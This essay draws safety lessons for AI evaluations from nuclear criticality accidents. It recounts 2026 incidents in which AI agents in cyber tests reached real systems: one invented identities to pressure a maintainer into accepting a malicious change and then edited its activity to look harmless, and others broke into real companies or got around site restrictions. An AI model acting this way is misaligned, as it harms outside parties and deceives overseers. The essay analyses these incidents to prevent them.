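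There is some evidence that a complete boundary holds. In August, Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations. Among the evaluations run inside its own sandbox software, the monitors found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach outside resources. But this review covered only one company's software and one summer's models. The monitors also found several misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to a compromise outside. In the four intrusions examined in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models could reach the internet only because someone had left access open by mistake. Unlike the distance between a control room and a reactor, isolation needs to be checked because someone can undo it by editing a settings file.

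### AISI's tests of July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. Each agent worked in a virtual machine that separated it from the rest of AISI's systems. AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers. It had also deliberately given the agents internet access, its standard practice in cyber testing, so they did not need a gap in the boundary to reach outside systems.

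On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through a network that hides the source of its traffic. The evaluation team soon found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. Within about an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines.

Their review of all 122 runs found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) places in nine of the model's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. AISI reported no unsanctioned actions in the remaining five models' 44 runs.

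The rate for Mythos 5 was therefore about 21%. Three independent runs at that rate would have a slightly better than even chance of producing at least one unsanctioned action, but these runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had made, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions also belonged to one long line of activity by a single agent, so the figure is a better description of that week's testing than of the model.

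That agent tried to get its malicious change accepted into the open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a real maintainer for approval. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only inside a secure environment built for the purpose. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and by alert people instead of a technical barrier.

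As AISI stresses, no agent escaped from its sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems. This is limited reassurance, because the sandbox separated the agents from AISI's infrastructure but left them connected to outside systems.

Willison was surprised that AISI had run these agents without any network sandboxing, and found it "entirely unsurprising" that they then attacked real targets. That criticism of the set-up seems right, though it is easier to make in hindsight. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as capabilities advanced. The 44 uneventful runs suggest that the decision may have been reasonable for some models and was plainly wrong for Mythos 5, but testers can only learn which kind of model they have by running the test.

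Better instructions would probably have helped. Out-Law, Pinsent Masons' legal news service, notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. AISI had thought such instructions unnecessary for models with alignment training. In several runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. But in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended, and went outside the scope anyway. Like Slotin's care with his screwdriver, an instruction can work many times and still fail once. If the agents had had no route to the internet, none of the 19 actions could have reached anyone, however poorly the testers had worded the prompt.

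### Anthropic's October report

The July cases all came from tests of hacking ability, but other evaluations may also be unsafe to run on the live web. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude. The model exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages.

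Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency, but it did not name the agencies. The New York Times, as quoted by Willison, reported, citing two sources, that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website. All were incomplete, and the department processed none.

Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal impact and were much less serious than the intrusions it had disclosed in July and September. That is fair as a judgment of damage, but the mild cases are also informative for deciding how to set up a test. An agent can send an unwanted form to a government office without any hacking skill, as long as it can reach the form. This is a reason to isolate even tests that nobody would describe as dangerous.

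By early September, Anthropic had cut off most outbound internet traffic as part of a wider tightening of its systems, according to Fortune (2026). *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company also suspended live web access for its internal evaluations after the October findings. The suspension covers evaluations, but some of the October cases also arose in internal use, where staff give Claude real work to do. An agent whose job is to use the web cannot be isolated from it, so developers have to rely on permissions, monitoring and the model's own conduct, much as a plant has to rely on safe practices where it cannot put its workers behind a wall.

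### What isolation costs

Moving the operators away was expensive and inconvenient for Los Alamos because machines had to do work previously done by hand, but it had almost no effect on accuracy. The multiplication factor of an assembly is the same whether the physicist is beside it or a quarter of a mile away, and the measurement is slightly cleaner without a human body reflecting neutrons. Isolating an AI agent, however, can change the result of an evaluation. An agent without internet access cannot look things up or download a tool it needs, so it may fail a task that it could complete if a real attacker were using it.

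AISI allowed access for both reasons, realism and the need for tools. The worry behind them is serious. If an isolated test makes a model look weaker than it is, the developer may release it with too little protection, and that could harm many more people than the test could. A somewhat less safe test might be worth accepting to avoid that.

The two reasons justify different amounts of access. Testers can provide tools without connecting the sandbox to the whole internet, either by installing them beforehand or by supplying them through a controlled local copy. This takes effort and will sometimes leave out something the agent would have used. The OpenAI case shows that the supply service itself has to be secure. Reproducing everything a human attacker could find online is harder, and no local copy will do it completely.

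Even so, AISI's own practice suggests that open internet access was seldom necessary. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and it is now building them into its cyber ranges while trying to keep as much realism as possible. By October, Anthropic described deliberate internet access as no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. Since AISI could do the rest of its work under such controls, it was probably not giving up much by extending them to these tests.

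Open access can also spoil the measurement it is meant to improve. A cyber range is meant to test whether an agent can get through a particular simulated network. In the most serious AISI case, the agent was not attempting that network while it was inventing people to pressure a volunteer. If the change had gone through, testers would have learned something alarming about the agent but nothing about the range. An agent with internet access may also find material left by another agent, as happened in July, and testers then no longer know which run was responsible for the result.

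Some questions do need the live web, such as whether an agent can work reliably on real sites that change from day to day. AISI's new rule allows for this by requiring testers to justify internet access in each case, where previously it was the default. The rule is weaker than the one at Los Alamos, where nobody could stand beside Godiva during a burst for any reason, and it relies on the kind of judgement that was out of date by July. It would be stronger if every justification expired when a more capable model arrived, so that testers had to make the case again before the first run. For hacking tests with the developers' filters removed, it is hard to see what justification would be good enough. Testers can allow for the fact that working offline may underestimate the model's ability when they report the result, but they cannot undo an attack on a real system.

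## Writing the plan and checking the set-up against it

AISI's new rule requires testers to write down why a test needs the internet. This helps only if they then run the test as written. In the intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the agents' machines had internet access, although under the plan the agents were to have none. Nuclear plants have a long history of such mismatches. Sometimes a person wrote down the wrong figure or carried out an order wrongly, and sometimes workers gradually replaced an approved procedure with easier, unapproved practice. This second pattern, called procedural drift, went on for thirteen years before the accident at Tokaimura on 30 September 1999.

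### How the procedure at Tokaimura changed

The plant belonged to JCO, a subsidiary of Sumitomo Metal Mining. Its staff mostly processed uranium for power stations, which contained at most 5% uranium-235, the fissile isotope. Occasionally they made a solution of uranium enriched to 18.8% for Joyo, an experimental reactor. Uranium this rich goes critical in much smaller amounts, so the procedure in JCO's licence required workers to process small batches one at a time and to hold the solution in columns too narrow for a chain reaction. Either precaution would have been enough alone. The columns were safe however much they held, and a single batch would have stayed well below critical even in a wide tank, according to *The Tokaï Mura Criticality Accident* (2001), an article in *Clefs CEA*, the magazine of France's atomic energy commission.

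The first pressure to depart from the licence came from the customer, PNC, the state corporation behind Joyo. PNC wanted the solution in each shipment of ten cans to have the same concentration. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Judgement on JCO Criticality Accident* explains that a laboratory analysis took several days, and a uniform shipment needed only one analysis. The licensed process had no step for blending batches, so JCO had to devise its own.

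| When | What changed | Why it looked harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Workers blended batches by sharing the solution out among small cans | The solution stayed in small containers |
| 1993 | They dissolved the powder in steel buckets instead of the dissolving tank | Each bucket still held one permitted batch, and the work took about an hour less |
| 1995 and 1996 | They mixed up to six or seven batches together in the storage columns | The narrow columns kept any amount subcritical |
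| September 1999 | They mixed seven batches in a wide tank with a stirrer | The columns had held the same amount without trouble |

*An Analysis of Tokaimura Nuclear Criticality Accident*, by Tsuchiya, Tanabe and colleagues, lists the reasons the workers gave afterwards. The columns were inconvenient for mixing, the working conditions were bad, and they wanted to finish early so that some newcomers could start their training at the first stage of the process. They also reasoned that an amount that had been safe in the columns would be safe in the tank. By 1996, the plant had given up the batch limit and was relying on the shape of the columns, probably without anyone noticing that this was now the only protection. In 1999, the workers gave up that protection too by using the tank. Each step removed only one protection, so each looked like a small change from something that already worked.

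The amount may also have looked familiar to the operators, because seven batches came to roughly the quantity that JCO's rules allowed for the uranium it usually processed. Clefs CEA concludes that they applied their experience with that uranium to the more enriched material. Nobody had displayed the different limits at the plant. Two of the three workers had never run this process, the third had a few months' experience of it, and JCO had not made the fuel for about three years.

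Sources partly disagree about who approved the changes. The US nuclear regulator's review for American fuel plants, NRC (2000), reported that JCO's manufacturing and quality divisions approved a second, unlicensed procedure without the safety division. According to Clefs CEA, the safety group approved the use of buckets. The accounts may differ because, after a reorganisation in 1992, the same person managed both safety and quality, so that person's approval could count as either. In both accounts, the Japanese regulator never saw the new procedure. Company spokesmen told the press that JCO had not submitted it because the company knew the regulator would refuse.

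The final change, to the wide tank, was not even in the company's own manual. According to Tsuchiya and colleagues, the workers asked an expert in the management whether they could mix the solution there, and the expert said yes, apparently thinking they meant the low-enriched uranium. Clefs CEA describes a supervisor asking a production engineer, who saw no need to consult the safety managers. These may be two accounts of the same conversation. Either way, a written request with a space for the enrichment level would probably have exposed the misunderstanding.

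According to Nuke Info Tokyo, JCO's customer knew that the licence did not cover the blending. The newsletter comes from a group that campaigns against nuclear power, and the defendants at JCO's trial had an interest in making the same argument. The regulator had licensed the building believing that a criticality accident there was impossible, and had not inspected it since 1992. It considered inspecting JCO in 1997, after a fire and explosion at another nuclear plant nearby, but decided against it because the company had reported no incidents.

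Tsuchiya and colleagues blame the accident on managers who did not understand the risk, combined with *kaizen*, the Japanese practice of continuous improvement led by workers. JCO's sales fell by almost half between 1991 and 1998, and it cut its technical staff from 34 to 20. Its improvement drives aimed at cost and quality, and managers often revised the manual after the workers had changed what they did, so the manual was a record of those changes and not a check on them. Furuta, Sasou and Kubota (2000), in *Human Factor Analysis of JCO Criticality Accident*, similarly call it a typical organisational accident, in which no hardware failed.

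Two of the three workers died. The authorities told about 310,000 people to stay indoors. JCO lost its licence and expected to pay at least $93 million in compensation. In March 2003, a court fined the company one million yen and gave suspended prison sentences to the former head of the plant and five other managers and supervisors.

### Two unlikely changes at once

The American standard for handling fissile material outside reactors, ANSI/ANS-8.1, contains the double contingency principle. Under this principle, a process should have enough margin that a criticality accident can't happen without at least two unlikely, independent changes in conditions at the same time. JCO's licensed process seems to have met this principle, since an accident required somebody to both exceed the batch limit and use the wrong vessel. The NRC blames managers for letting the workers lose that double protection.

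The word "independent" matters because of how probabilities combine. For two failures A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose two failures, A and B, each have a one in a thousand chance of happening in a given year. If they are independent, the chance of both is one in a million. If B follows A half the time, the chance of both is one in 2,000. At JCO, both failures came from the same wish to blend a whole shipment quickly, so the second was far more likely than if the two had been independent.

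The phrase "at the same time" matters too, because a failure that nobody finds is still there when the next one comes. Suppose a control fails at random λ times a year on average, and somebody checks and repairs it every T years. If λT is small, the control is out of action about λT/2 of the time. A control that fails once in ten years is therefore out of action about 5% of the time with yearly checks, and about 0.1% with weekly ones. JCO's batch limit had stopped working as a control by 1995 and no check restored it, so a single further change was enough to cause the accident.

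The other plant accidents support this emphasis on checking. McLaughlin and colleagues attribute none of the 22 to a safety analyst's faulty calculation or to equipment failure alone. The calculations were sound for conditions that no longer held. They therefore advise that important instructions, information and changes to procedure always be in writing, and that supervisors ask themselves when they last saw the job done properly. Supervisors need to ask this because written instructions can be wrong, or people may ignore them.

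### A telephone call, a written order and a photograph

In December 1965, workers at Mayak were recovering uranium from waste that normally contained less than 1% uranium. A supervisor broke the rules by sending a much richer batch, number 1726, through the furnaces meant for this waste. The laboratory measured the batch at 44% uranium and recorded this in its own book but not on the card that accompanied the batch. An operator noticed that the figure was missing and telephoned the laboratory, which mistakenly gave the result for batch 1826, 0.32%. The operator copied this onto the card and the container. The next day, an operator loaded a vessel with seven times its uranium limit. The vessel went critical eleven times, but nobody received more than 0.3 rem.

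The blank on the card had at least led the operator to ask a question, but the operator stopped asking after getting the wrong figure. That figure looked normal because the supervisor had already put the batch among waste with very little uranium. Reading the batch number back over the telephone, or comparing the card with the laboratory's book, would have caught the error.

Two weeks later, at Mol in Belgium, the operator of an experimental reactor called VENUS wanted to try a new pattern of neutron-absorbing rods, and gave a technician a written order to insert one rod by hand and then remove another. The order ignored the reactor's safety report, which forbade anyone to move such a rod in the core without first emptying the tank. The technician also pulled the second rod out before putting the first one in, and did not wait for a control rod that was still moving into place. The reactor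 went critical beneath the technician, who saw a glow, dropped the rod and left. The dose was about 500 rem to the chest and nearly 4,000 rem at the tip of the left foot, which surgeons had to amputate.

If the tank had been empty, as the rule required, the wrong sequence should have done no harm. The operator had planned steps that kept the reactor below critical throughout, but only if the technician followed each one exactly. Checking the order against the standing rules before anyone acted on it would have restored the margin for error.

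The third mismatch occurred at Los Alamos on 11 August 2011, when technicians who had made eight plutonium rods wanted to photograph them. They hoped to impress their bosses, according to Center for Public Integrity's *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (2017). Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Occurrence Report* (2011) describes what a worker then did inside the glovebox, the sealed cabinet that held the rods. He took the rods out of the containers that kept them apart. He moved four of them next to the other four, which put too much material in one place. He then used the metal bar that marked the boundary between the two groups as a prop. Each action removed a control that the safety analysis relied on, but no chain reaction started.

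The worker had seen the limits posted on the glovebox but had not read them. The gloveboxes he normally used held very small amounts and had no dividing bar. He had also watched this same material being cast in one piece, so putting the rods together did not seem dangerous to him. He was not authorised to work in this glovebox, but ordinary workers had no access to the list of who was responsible for each one. The laboratory had issued a notice about this in March and promised further instructions, which investigators could not find. The informal daily plan covered photography under general foundry work, so it did not show that anyone would handle the rods differently.

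Nobody was in a hurry, since the rods were due to stay in place for a month or more. Drift and confusion can therefore arise without the commercial pressure that JCO was under. A colleague who came in shortly afterwards saw that something was wrong, but suggested that the worker put the rods back. The rule was to touch nothing and keep everyone at least 15 feet away, because moving fissile material in an unknown state can make matters worse. Both had been trained to respond this way but had never had to do it.

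### The open connection of 2026

Anthropic attributes the false statement in its prompt to a misunderstanding with Irregular, which built the environments, and says neither company knew the connection was open. Anthropic's July review found six runs, which made up three incidents.

In the first incident, which accounted for four of the six runs, the fictional company Claude had to attack shared its name with a real website. Claude had difficulty reaching the simulated target, so it found the real company online, broke into it and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude uploaded the malicious package after a document inside the simulation mentioned software that did not exist. In the third, Claude could not reach its target and scanned roughly 9,000 outside systems before breaking into one. Anthropic found the fourth intrusion, from January, only after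 a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. It also came from an environment built by the same partner. Anthropic therefore did not discover that a connection was open until about half a year after the first known intrusion.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the first case from the builder's side. Irregular's engineers normally check that an invented name isn't already in use, but they missed the real website because it was obscure. Their instructions gave the model the company's name and the internal addresses of the simulated target, and in the vast majority of runs the model stayed at those addresses. In a handful of runs it targeted the real website instead, and in one it went to another site with a similar name.

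More than one developer used this scenario. Irregular says that a few unnamed customers had the same incident, and that the later public disclosures concerned the same underlying issue. OpenAI's August case, in which a model attacked a real website that shared a fictional target's name, fits this description. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). If Irregular is right, several developers relied on the same faulty environment, so the incidents they disclosed were not independent failures. Apparently none of them had found the fault by measuring the connection for itself.

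The telephone call at Mayak is the closest parallel among the nuclear cases. People relied on a false entry in the record when somebody might otherwise have asked a question. The agent read the same false entry. Anthropic thinks a truthful prompt might have changed what Claude did, although its later experiments suggest that Mythos 5 would have behaved much the same.

This also resembles Tokaimura, though more in the material than in the procedure. JCO's workers handled more enriched uranium with habits they had learned on less enriched uranium. When Anthropic began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025, it used 40 small challenges and a much less capable model. It now says that a test range containing only fictional scenarios can look low-risk because nothing inside it is real, and that this way of thinking has to change as models improve. An open connection that an early model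 would never have found became dangerous as models improved, even though nobody had changed the network.

A long series of uneventful runs could not have shown that the set-up was correct. Irregular puts the incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Taking one in 10,000 as the rate, and treating the runs as independent, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in n runs is

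P(no incident) = (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

For 1,000 runs this is about 90%, and for 10,000 runs it is still 37%, even though the connection is open the whole time. JCO had likewise used its buckets in several campaigns before 1999 without an accident. Testers have to try a connection to find out whether it is closed.

### A record for each test

A record comparing the plan with the actual set-up can be short. The invented example below is for a hacking test that a developer has hired an outside company to host. It shows the set-up on the morning before the first run.

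| Intended state | Who measured the actual state, and how | Result | Changed since the last run | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's machine cannot reach the internet | The host's engineer, using the agent's own account, tried to contact an outside server that the developer owns | The server answered | The host rebuilt the machine on Monday | Refused |
| Every company, website and software package in the scenario is fictional | The developer's engineer looked up each name in the public registers | One name belongs to a live website | Someone registered the website last month | Refused |
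| The agent can reach the simulated target and complete the task | The host's engineer did the task from the agent's account | Completed | Nothing | Host and developer |
| The prompt describes the network correctly and lists the permitted targets | The developer's engineer compared the prompt with the results above | The prompt says there is no internet access, which is false | New wording | Refused |
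| The model and its safeguards are those in the plan | The developer's engineer read the version and settings from the running system | As planned | A more capable model, with its filters off | Host and developer, after a fresh review |

The entries in the second column have to be observations. Copying "no internet access" from a settings file would only repeat the plan, much as the card at Mayak only recorded what somebody had said on the telephone. Equipment can also change until it no longer matches its design documents, as it did before a 1997 accident at Novosibirsk in Russia. Two tanks there were shaped to keep uranium solution subcritical, but McLaughlin and colleagues report that they had gradually bulged until the space inside was, at some points, about a third wider than the drawings showed. Deposits of uranium had also built up in them. Nobody had measured either change before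 the tanks went critical.

The fourth column is for changes that nobody thinks of as changes to the set-up. At Tokaimura the building was the same, but the uranium was more highly enriched than usual and the crew was new. For an AI test, a new model belongs in this column even if every machine is identical. NRC describes an American plant handling highly enriched uranium that needs the regulator's approval to restart any process that has been idle for more than two years. The Joyo line had been idle for about three years. A test environment could have a similar time limit, which should be much shorter because models change quickly.

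Both companies should give approval, because the 2026 fault came from what each believed about the other's work. Approval also has to come after the measurements. JCO's managers approved a description of the work, and so did whoever accepted a prompt that said there was no internet. In the example, both companies would see that the outside server answered before they could approve the first line.

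Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, so nobody could fill in this table by hand before each one. But only the first two lines need repeating that often, and a short program can try the connection and look up the names in seconds, then block the run if either result is wrong. An engineer can go through the rest once for each environment and model. Making the check easy also improves safety, because testers will be tempted to skip a tedious one. Similarly, McLaughlin and colleagues think that more convenient equipment might have prevented the accident in Japan.

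### Which checks would have caught the fault

The connection test is the most valuable line in the record. One attempt to reach an outside server along the same route would have revealed the open connection behind each of the four Claude intrusions. Anthropic also lists carefully validating every internet path before the test among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

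Looking up names would have caught less. It could have prevented the attacks on the company with the shared name, and in the second incident it would have shown that nobody had claimed the software package's name on the real library. It would not have prevented the third incident, in which Claude searched thousands of unrelated systems, or the run that strayed to a similar name. Irregular now plans to repeat its name check before every run, because new websites appear all the time. Builders could avoid sharing a name with a real website by using endings such as ".test", which the internet's standards body reserves so that no real site can have them. This is comparable to using a vessel with a safe shape, but it would make the scenario less realistic, and a model might notice.

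Trying out the task beforehand might have helped indirectly. In the first and third incidents, Claude looked elsewhere after it had trouble reaching the simulated target. If a fault in the environment caused the trouble, an engineer attempting the task would have found it, and the agent would have had less reason to search outside. The trial would have revealed nothing if the task worked and the model was failing at it.

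In terms of the double contingency principle, the first incident required two failures, an open connection and a shared name. The other two July incidents required only the open connection, because any real system could have become the target. The prompt was not a second barrier, because it contained a supposed fact about the network and no limit on where Claude could look. Closing the connection would have given the tests only one good control. A second would require a way to stop an agent that gets out, or a prompt with a clear scope and a model that reliably stays within it.

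Such a record also does little to help when the set-up matches the plan but the plan is unsafe. In AISI's July tests the internet access was deliberate, so a connection test would have confirmed that the set-up was as intended. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a service they were allowed to use. An engineer who tried the ordinary routes beforehand would have found them closed. A connection test shows only that the routes somebody tried are closed, and a capable agent may try others. Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards would prevent most incidents like its own, but warns that this may stop being true as models become stronger.

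## Staffing the test: lone experimenters and the two-person rule

At nuclear laboratories, skilled people working alone made errors that a colleague could have caught quickly. The usual remedy is a two-person rule, which requires a second qualified person to be present for a hazardous step or to approve it. But the accident record also includes pairs of experts who made mistakes together, so the second person has to do more than be present.

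### Alone with the assembly

In April 1953, a team of about ten at Sarov, a Soviet weapons laboratory then called Arzamas-16, was using a machine with a table that raised one part of a plutonium assembly towards another. The operator placed steel stops between the parts by hand to limit how close they could come. On 9 April, while most of the team was at lunch, one operator carried on alone, against the regulations, and fitted stops half as thick as the plan required. The parts came too close together, and the resulting chain reaction melted some of the plutonium. The operator, in an adjacent control room, stopped the reaction by pressing the button that lowered the table. A colleague comparing the stops with the plan would probably have seen the mistake. McLaughlin and colleagues report that the investigators also faulted the machine, because its safety system could cope only with slow changes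 and offered no protection against negligence, and that the laboratory dismantled it.

The technician who died at the RA-2 reactor in Buenos Aires had 14 years' experience. The accident happened at 4:10 on a Friday afternoon, 23 September 1983, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 83-66* (1983). RA-2 ran at a tenth of a watt, and staff used it to test different fuel arrangements. They were supposed to drain all the water before moving any fuel, because water slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to cause fission. The technician drained at most part of it and left two fuel elements next to the core that should have been removed, then started inserting two others without their neutron-absorbing plates. The second was only partly in when the reactor went prompt critical.

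Argentina's atomic energy commission investigated the accident, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 83-66, Supplement 1* (1984) contains a translation of its report. Neither a safety official nor the operations supervisor had agreed to the work or was present. Two people were in the control room, but that did nothing to prevent a mistake at the tank. The investigators thought many years without an incident had made staff too confident about minor operations. They also found that more urgent parts of the nuclear programme had taken priority.

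A. N. Zakharov, who died at Sarov in June 1997, had carried out several hundred critical experiments. He thought he was rebuilding an assembly that had worked safely in 1972, but he miscopied one digit of the reflector's outer diameter from the original logbook, which made the reflector much thicker than the original. He hadn't completed the paperwork, and he was alone in the hall, although the procedures required a supervisor there, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in *The Criticality Accident in Sarov* (2001). The first upper piece of the reflector slipped from his gloved hand as he went to place it, and the assembly went prompt critical. He walked out, closed the doors and told his colleagues that he expected to die. Staff needed six and a half days to stop the reaction by remote control.

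Daghlian was working alone too. Experience did not protect any of these people, and it may have made them less careful. A long safe record proves little about a person's method, just as it proves little about a test set-up. Someone who runs a one in 500 risk of a serious accident in each experiment has a better than even chance of completing 300 unharmed, and would probably take that record as strong evidence that the method was sound. A colleague without such a record may be more willing to ask for the calculation.

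### Two people and the same mistake

On Friday 5 April 1968, two specialists at Chelyabinsk-70, a Soviet weapons laboratory in the Urals, stayed after hours to repeat that day's experiment with one change, a plastic ball filling the hollow centre of the uranium. Both had theatre tickets for that evening. The senior specialist had prepared the procedure and expected the ball to have little effect. He lowered the upper half of the reflector with a hoist while his junior colleague guided it with both hands. They had left the lower half of the reflector much too high after the daytime experiment, and investigators identified this as the primary cause of the accident. The assembly passed prompt critical just before the upper half touched the core. The junior specialist died after three days, and the senior one after 54.

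The laboratory's rules also required a third specialist in the control room, which was empty that evening, and a health physicist (a radiation safety specialist), whom nobody had told about the experiment. The pair had left off an instrument that would have warned them that the assembly was approaching criticality. The senior specialist's procedure disregarded one of the laboratory's main rules, which was to assume that any unmeasured system was critical. The investigation blamed overconfidence, haste, and poor control by managers and health physics staff.

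The junior specialist was qualified, but he was carrying out a senior colleague's plan and had both hands on the reflector, so he was badly placed to question the plan or notice that an instrument was silent. The colleague who was absent from the control room would have been better placed to do both.

At Sarov in 1963, the two men who received serious doses were the chief of the facility and its operations engineer. Their machine was only for assemblies that staff had already tested on another machine, but they had skipped those tests. Two days after building the assembly, they left the plutonium in place while adjusting the lifting mechanism with unauthorised attachments, and the assembly closed. The automatic shutdown did not work because its detectors were off. McLaughlin and colleagues call these gross violations of the operating procedures. The chief, who should have stopped the work,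 was doing it himself, and the only other person there presumably reported to him.

A second person may also know too little to object. In February 1971, a supervisor at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow switched on a pump to add water to a tank of fuel rods, without waiting for the console operator or the supervising physicist. Nobody had done the calculations for that arrangement, and the supervisor judged it far from critical. The supervisor then stood by the tank, discussing the experiment with a scientist visiting for training. When they saw a blue glow on the ceiling and heard the neutron counter speed up, both thought something had happened in another facility. Each received about 1,500 rem to the feet.

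Of the eight fatal accidents in reactors and critical experiments, only three (Daghlian's, the one at RA-2 and Zakharov's) involved someone working on the assembly alone. In the other five, which killed nine of the 12 people who died, at least two people were beside the assembly. A second person's presence is therefore not enough to prevent a fatal accident, though this count leaves out any accidents that were avoided because a colleague caught an error. A second person beside the assembly is also at risk. A supervisor in the hall with Zakharov, as the rules required, might have caught his mistake or might have received a dangerous dose along with him. It is safer for the second person to check the figures beforehand and then watch from the control room.

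### How much a second checker adds

Suppose that two people check every plan and that each misses 10% of the errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But they may both be relying on the same wrong document, or have the same mistaken idea of how the equipment works. Suppose that 30% of each person's misses have a cause like this, which affects both people at once. Then 3% of errors get past both for the shared reason, and the other 7% coincide only by chance:

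P(both miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.03 + 0.07² ≈ 0.035

Here p is the share of errors each person misses, and β is the share of those misses that have a common cause. The result, about 3.5%, is much lower than the 10% that one checker misses, but three and a half times the 1% expected if the two people's misses were independent.

Adding more checkers helps little. A third checker with the same blind spot lowers the figure to 0.03 + 0.07³, or about 3.03%, and further checkers like this can't bring it below 3%. Reducing the shared part from 30% to 10% lowers it to about 1.8% with only two people. A laboratory therefore gains more by choosing a second checker who works differently from the first than by adding a third.

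Several readers seem to have missed Zakharov's wrong digit for this reason. Klein's *Evaluation of the 17 June 1997 Criticality Accident at Arzamas-16* (1998) reproduces a list of 30 old experiments that Sarov sent to Los Alamos in May 1997 for an international databank. Zakharov was one of the list's eight authors, and the entry for what was almost certainly the fatal assembly already contains the wrong diameter. Six days before the accident, two people at Los Alamos reviewed the list and chose seven experiments, including this one. They were choosing databank entries, not approving an operation, so it would be unfair to call this a failed safety review. Still, none of the ten people named on the list or the reply corrected the figure.

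The same entry recorded a measurement of an assembly slightly below critical. After the accident, Los Alamos calculated that an assembly with the listed diameter would have a k of about 1.09, far above prompt critical. The entry therefore contradicted itself, and anyone who calculated k from the listed dimensions would have noticed. Klein wrote before the official Russian account came out and relied partly on press reports, but his point that a peer reviewer would have asked for this calculation doesn't depend on those reports.

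Redoing a calculation is a much more independent check than rereading it, but it can still miss errors. Before a 1952 excursion at Los Alamos, two people separately made the same arithmetical mistake. The second checker should preferably use a different method.

### Staffing rules for critical experiments

The American standard for critical experiments is ANSI/ANS-1, first issued in 1967. Its 2000 edition, reaffirmed in 2007 and 2012, is the American Nuclear Society's *Conduct of Critical Experiments*. *Conduct of Critical Experiments* tells management to assign responsibility for safety "unambiguously and singularly" and requires an independent review of each new programme of experiments. Putting one person in charge and having another review the plan makes both jobs clear, which avoids the risk that two people sharing responsibility will each assume the other has checked the experiment.

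Los Alamos's *Operating Procedures for the Pajarito Site Critical Assembly Facility* (Malenfant, 1983), which applies an earlier edition of the standard, requires a crew chief and at least one other crew member for each experiment. At least two people must enter the building that houses the assembly whenever anyone works on it, and the crew must have a third member if the control room also needs someone. The two specialists at Chelyabinsk-70 broke a similar requirement.

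Any experiment with enough material to come near criticality also needs a written plan, which the head of the group, the head of the division and the chairman of a nuclear safety committee must all approve. The plan lapses after two years unless the committee chairman and the group head renew it, which gives some protection against the confidence that grows when years pass without incident.

If any crew member is dissatisfied with the safety of a procedure, the crew must halt until everyone is convinced that it can continue safely, so a junior member can stop the chief. Similarly, the standard requires at least two safety devices, and the American Nuclear Society's *ANS Issues a Response to an Inquiry on ANS-1-2000 (R2024)* (2026) confirms that each must be able to shut down the assembly by itself. Requiring two devices to trigger, or two people to agree, before an experiment stops would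 be less safe than relying on one.

*Procedure for Critical Experiment*, a document in North Carolina State University's library, requires that all participants fully understand the experiment and that one person direct it without doing any manual work. The director can then pay attention to the experiment as a whole, which neither man at Chelyabinsk-70 could do.

None of these rules helps if people can ignore them. The lone operator of 1953, the pair of 1968 and Zakharov all broke existing staffing rules. The IAEA reports that the rules and controls at Sarov were considered adequate and still failed. It recommends engineering controls where a serious accident is possible, because no organisation can be certain that people will follow procedures. Los Alamos used such a control to keep people out of the assembly building. A single key opened the gate and switched on remote operation, and it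 stayed locked in the control-room switch while the assembly ran, so nobody could use it to open the gate. A similar control for staffing would need two keys held by two people. Klein reports that the Russians had resisted cameras in their experimental halls because they suspected a cover for spying, but after the Sarov accident were reconsidering them as a way to enforce the two-person rule.

### Three decisions that need two people

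An AI developer cannot assign two people to every run. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in July 2026. If two people each spent five minutes on every run, they would need about 23,500 hours in total, or some 13 years of one person's working time. Five minutes would also reveal little about a run that lasts 30 hours. The two-person rule is better suited to the few points where somebody makes a whole set of runs more dangerous.

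Some developers already use a two-person rule to prevent theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) lists two-party authorisation among the company's controls on access to model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Similar software could block an evaluation from starting until two people have approved it. The following scheme is a suggestion based on the accidents above.

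| Decision | Second approver | What that person checks directly | When the approval lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching a set of runs | An engineer who did not build the environment | The measured set-up, and one trial of the task | When the set ends, or when the model, prompt or environment changes |
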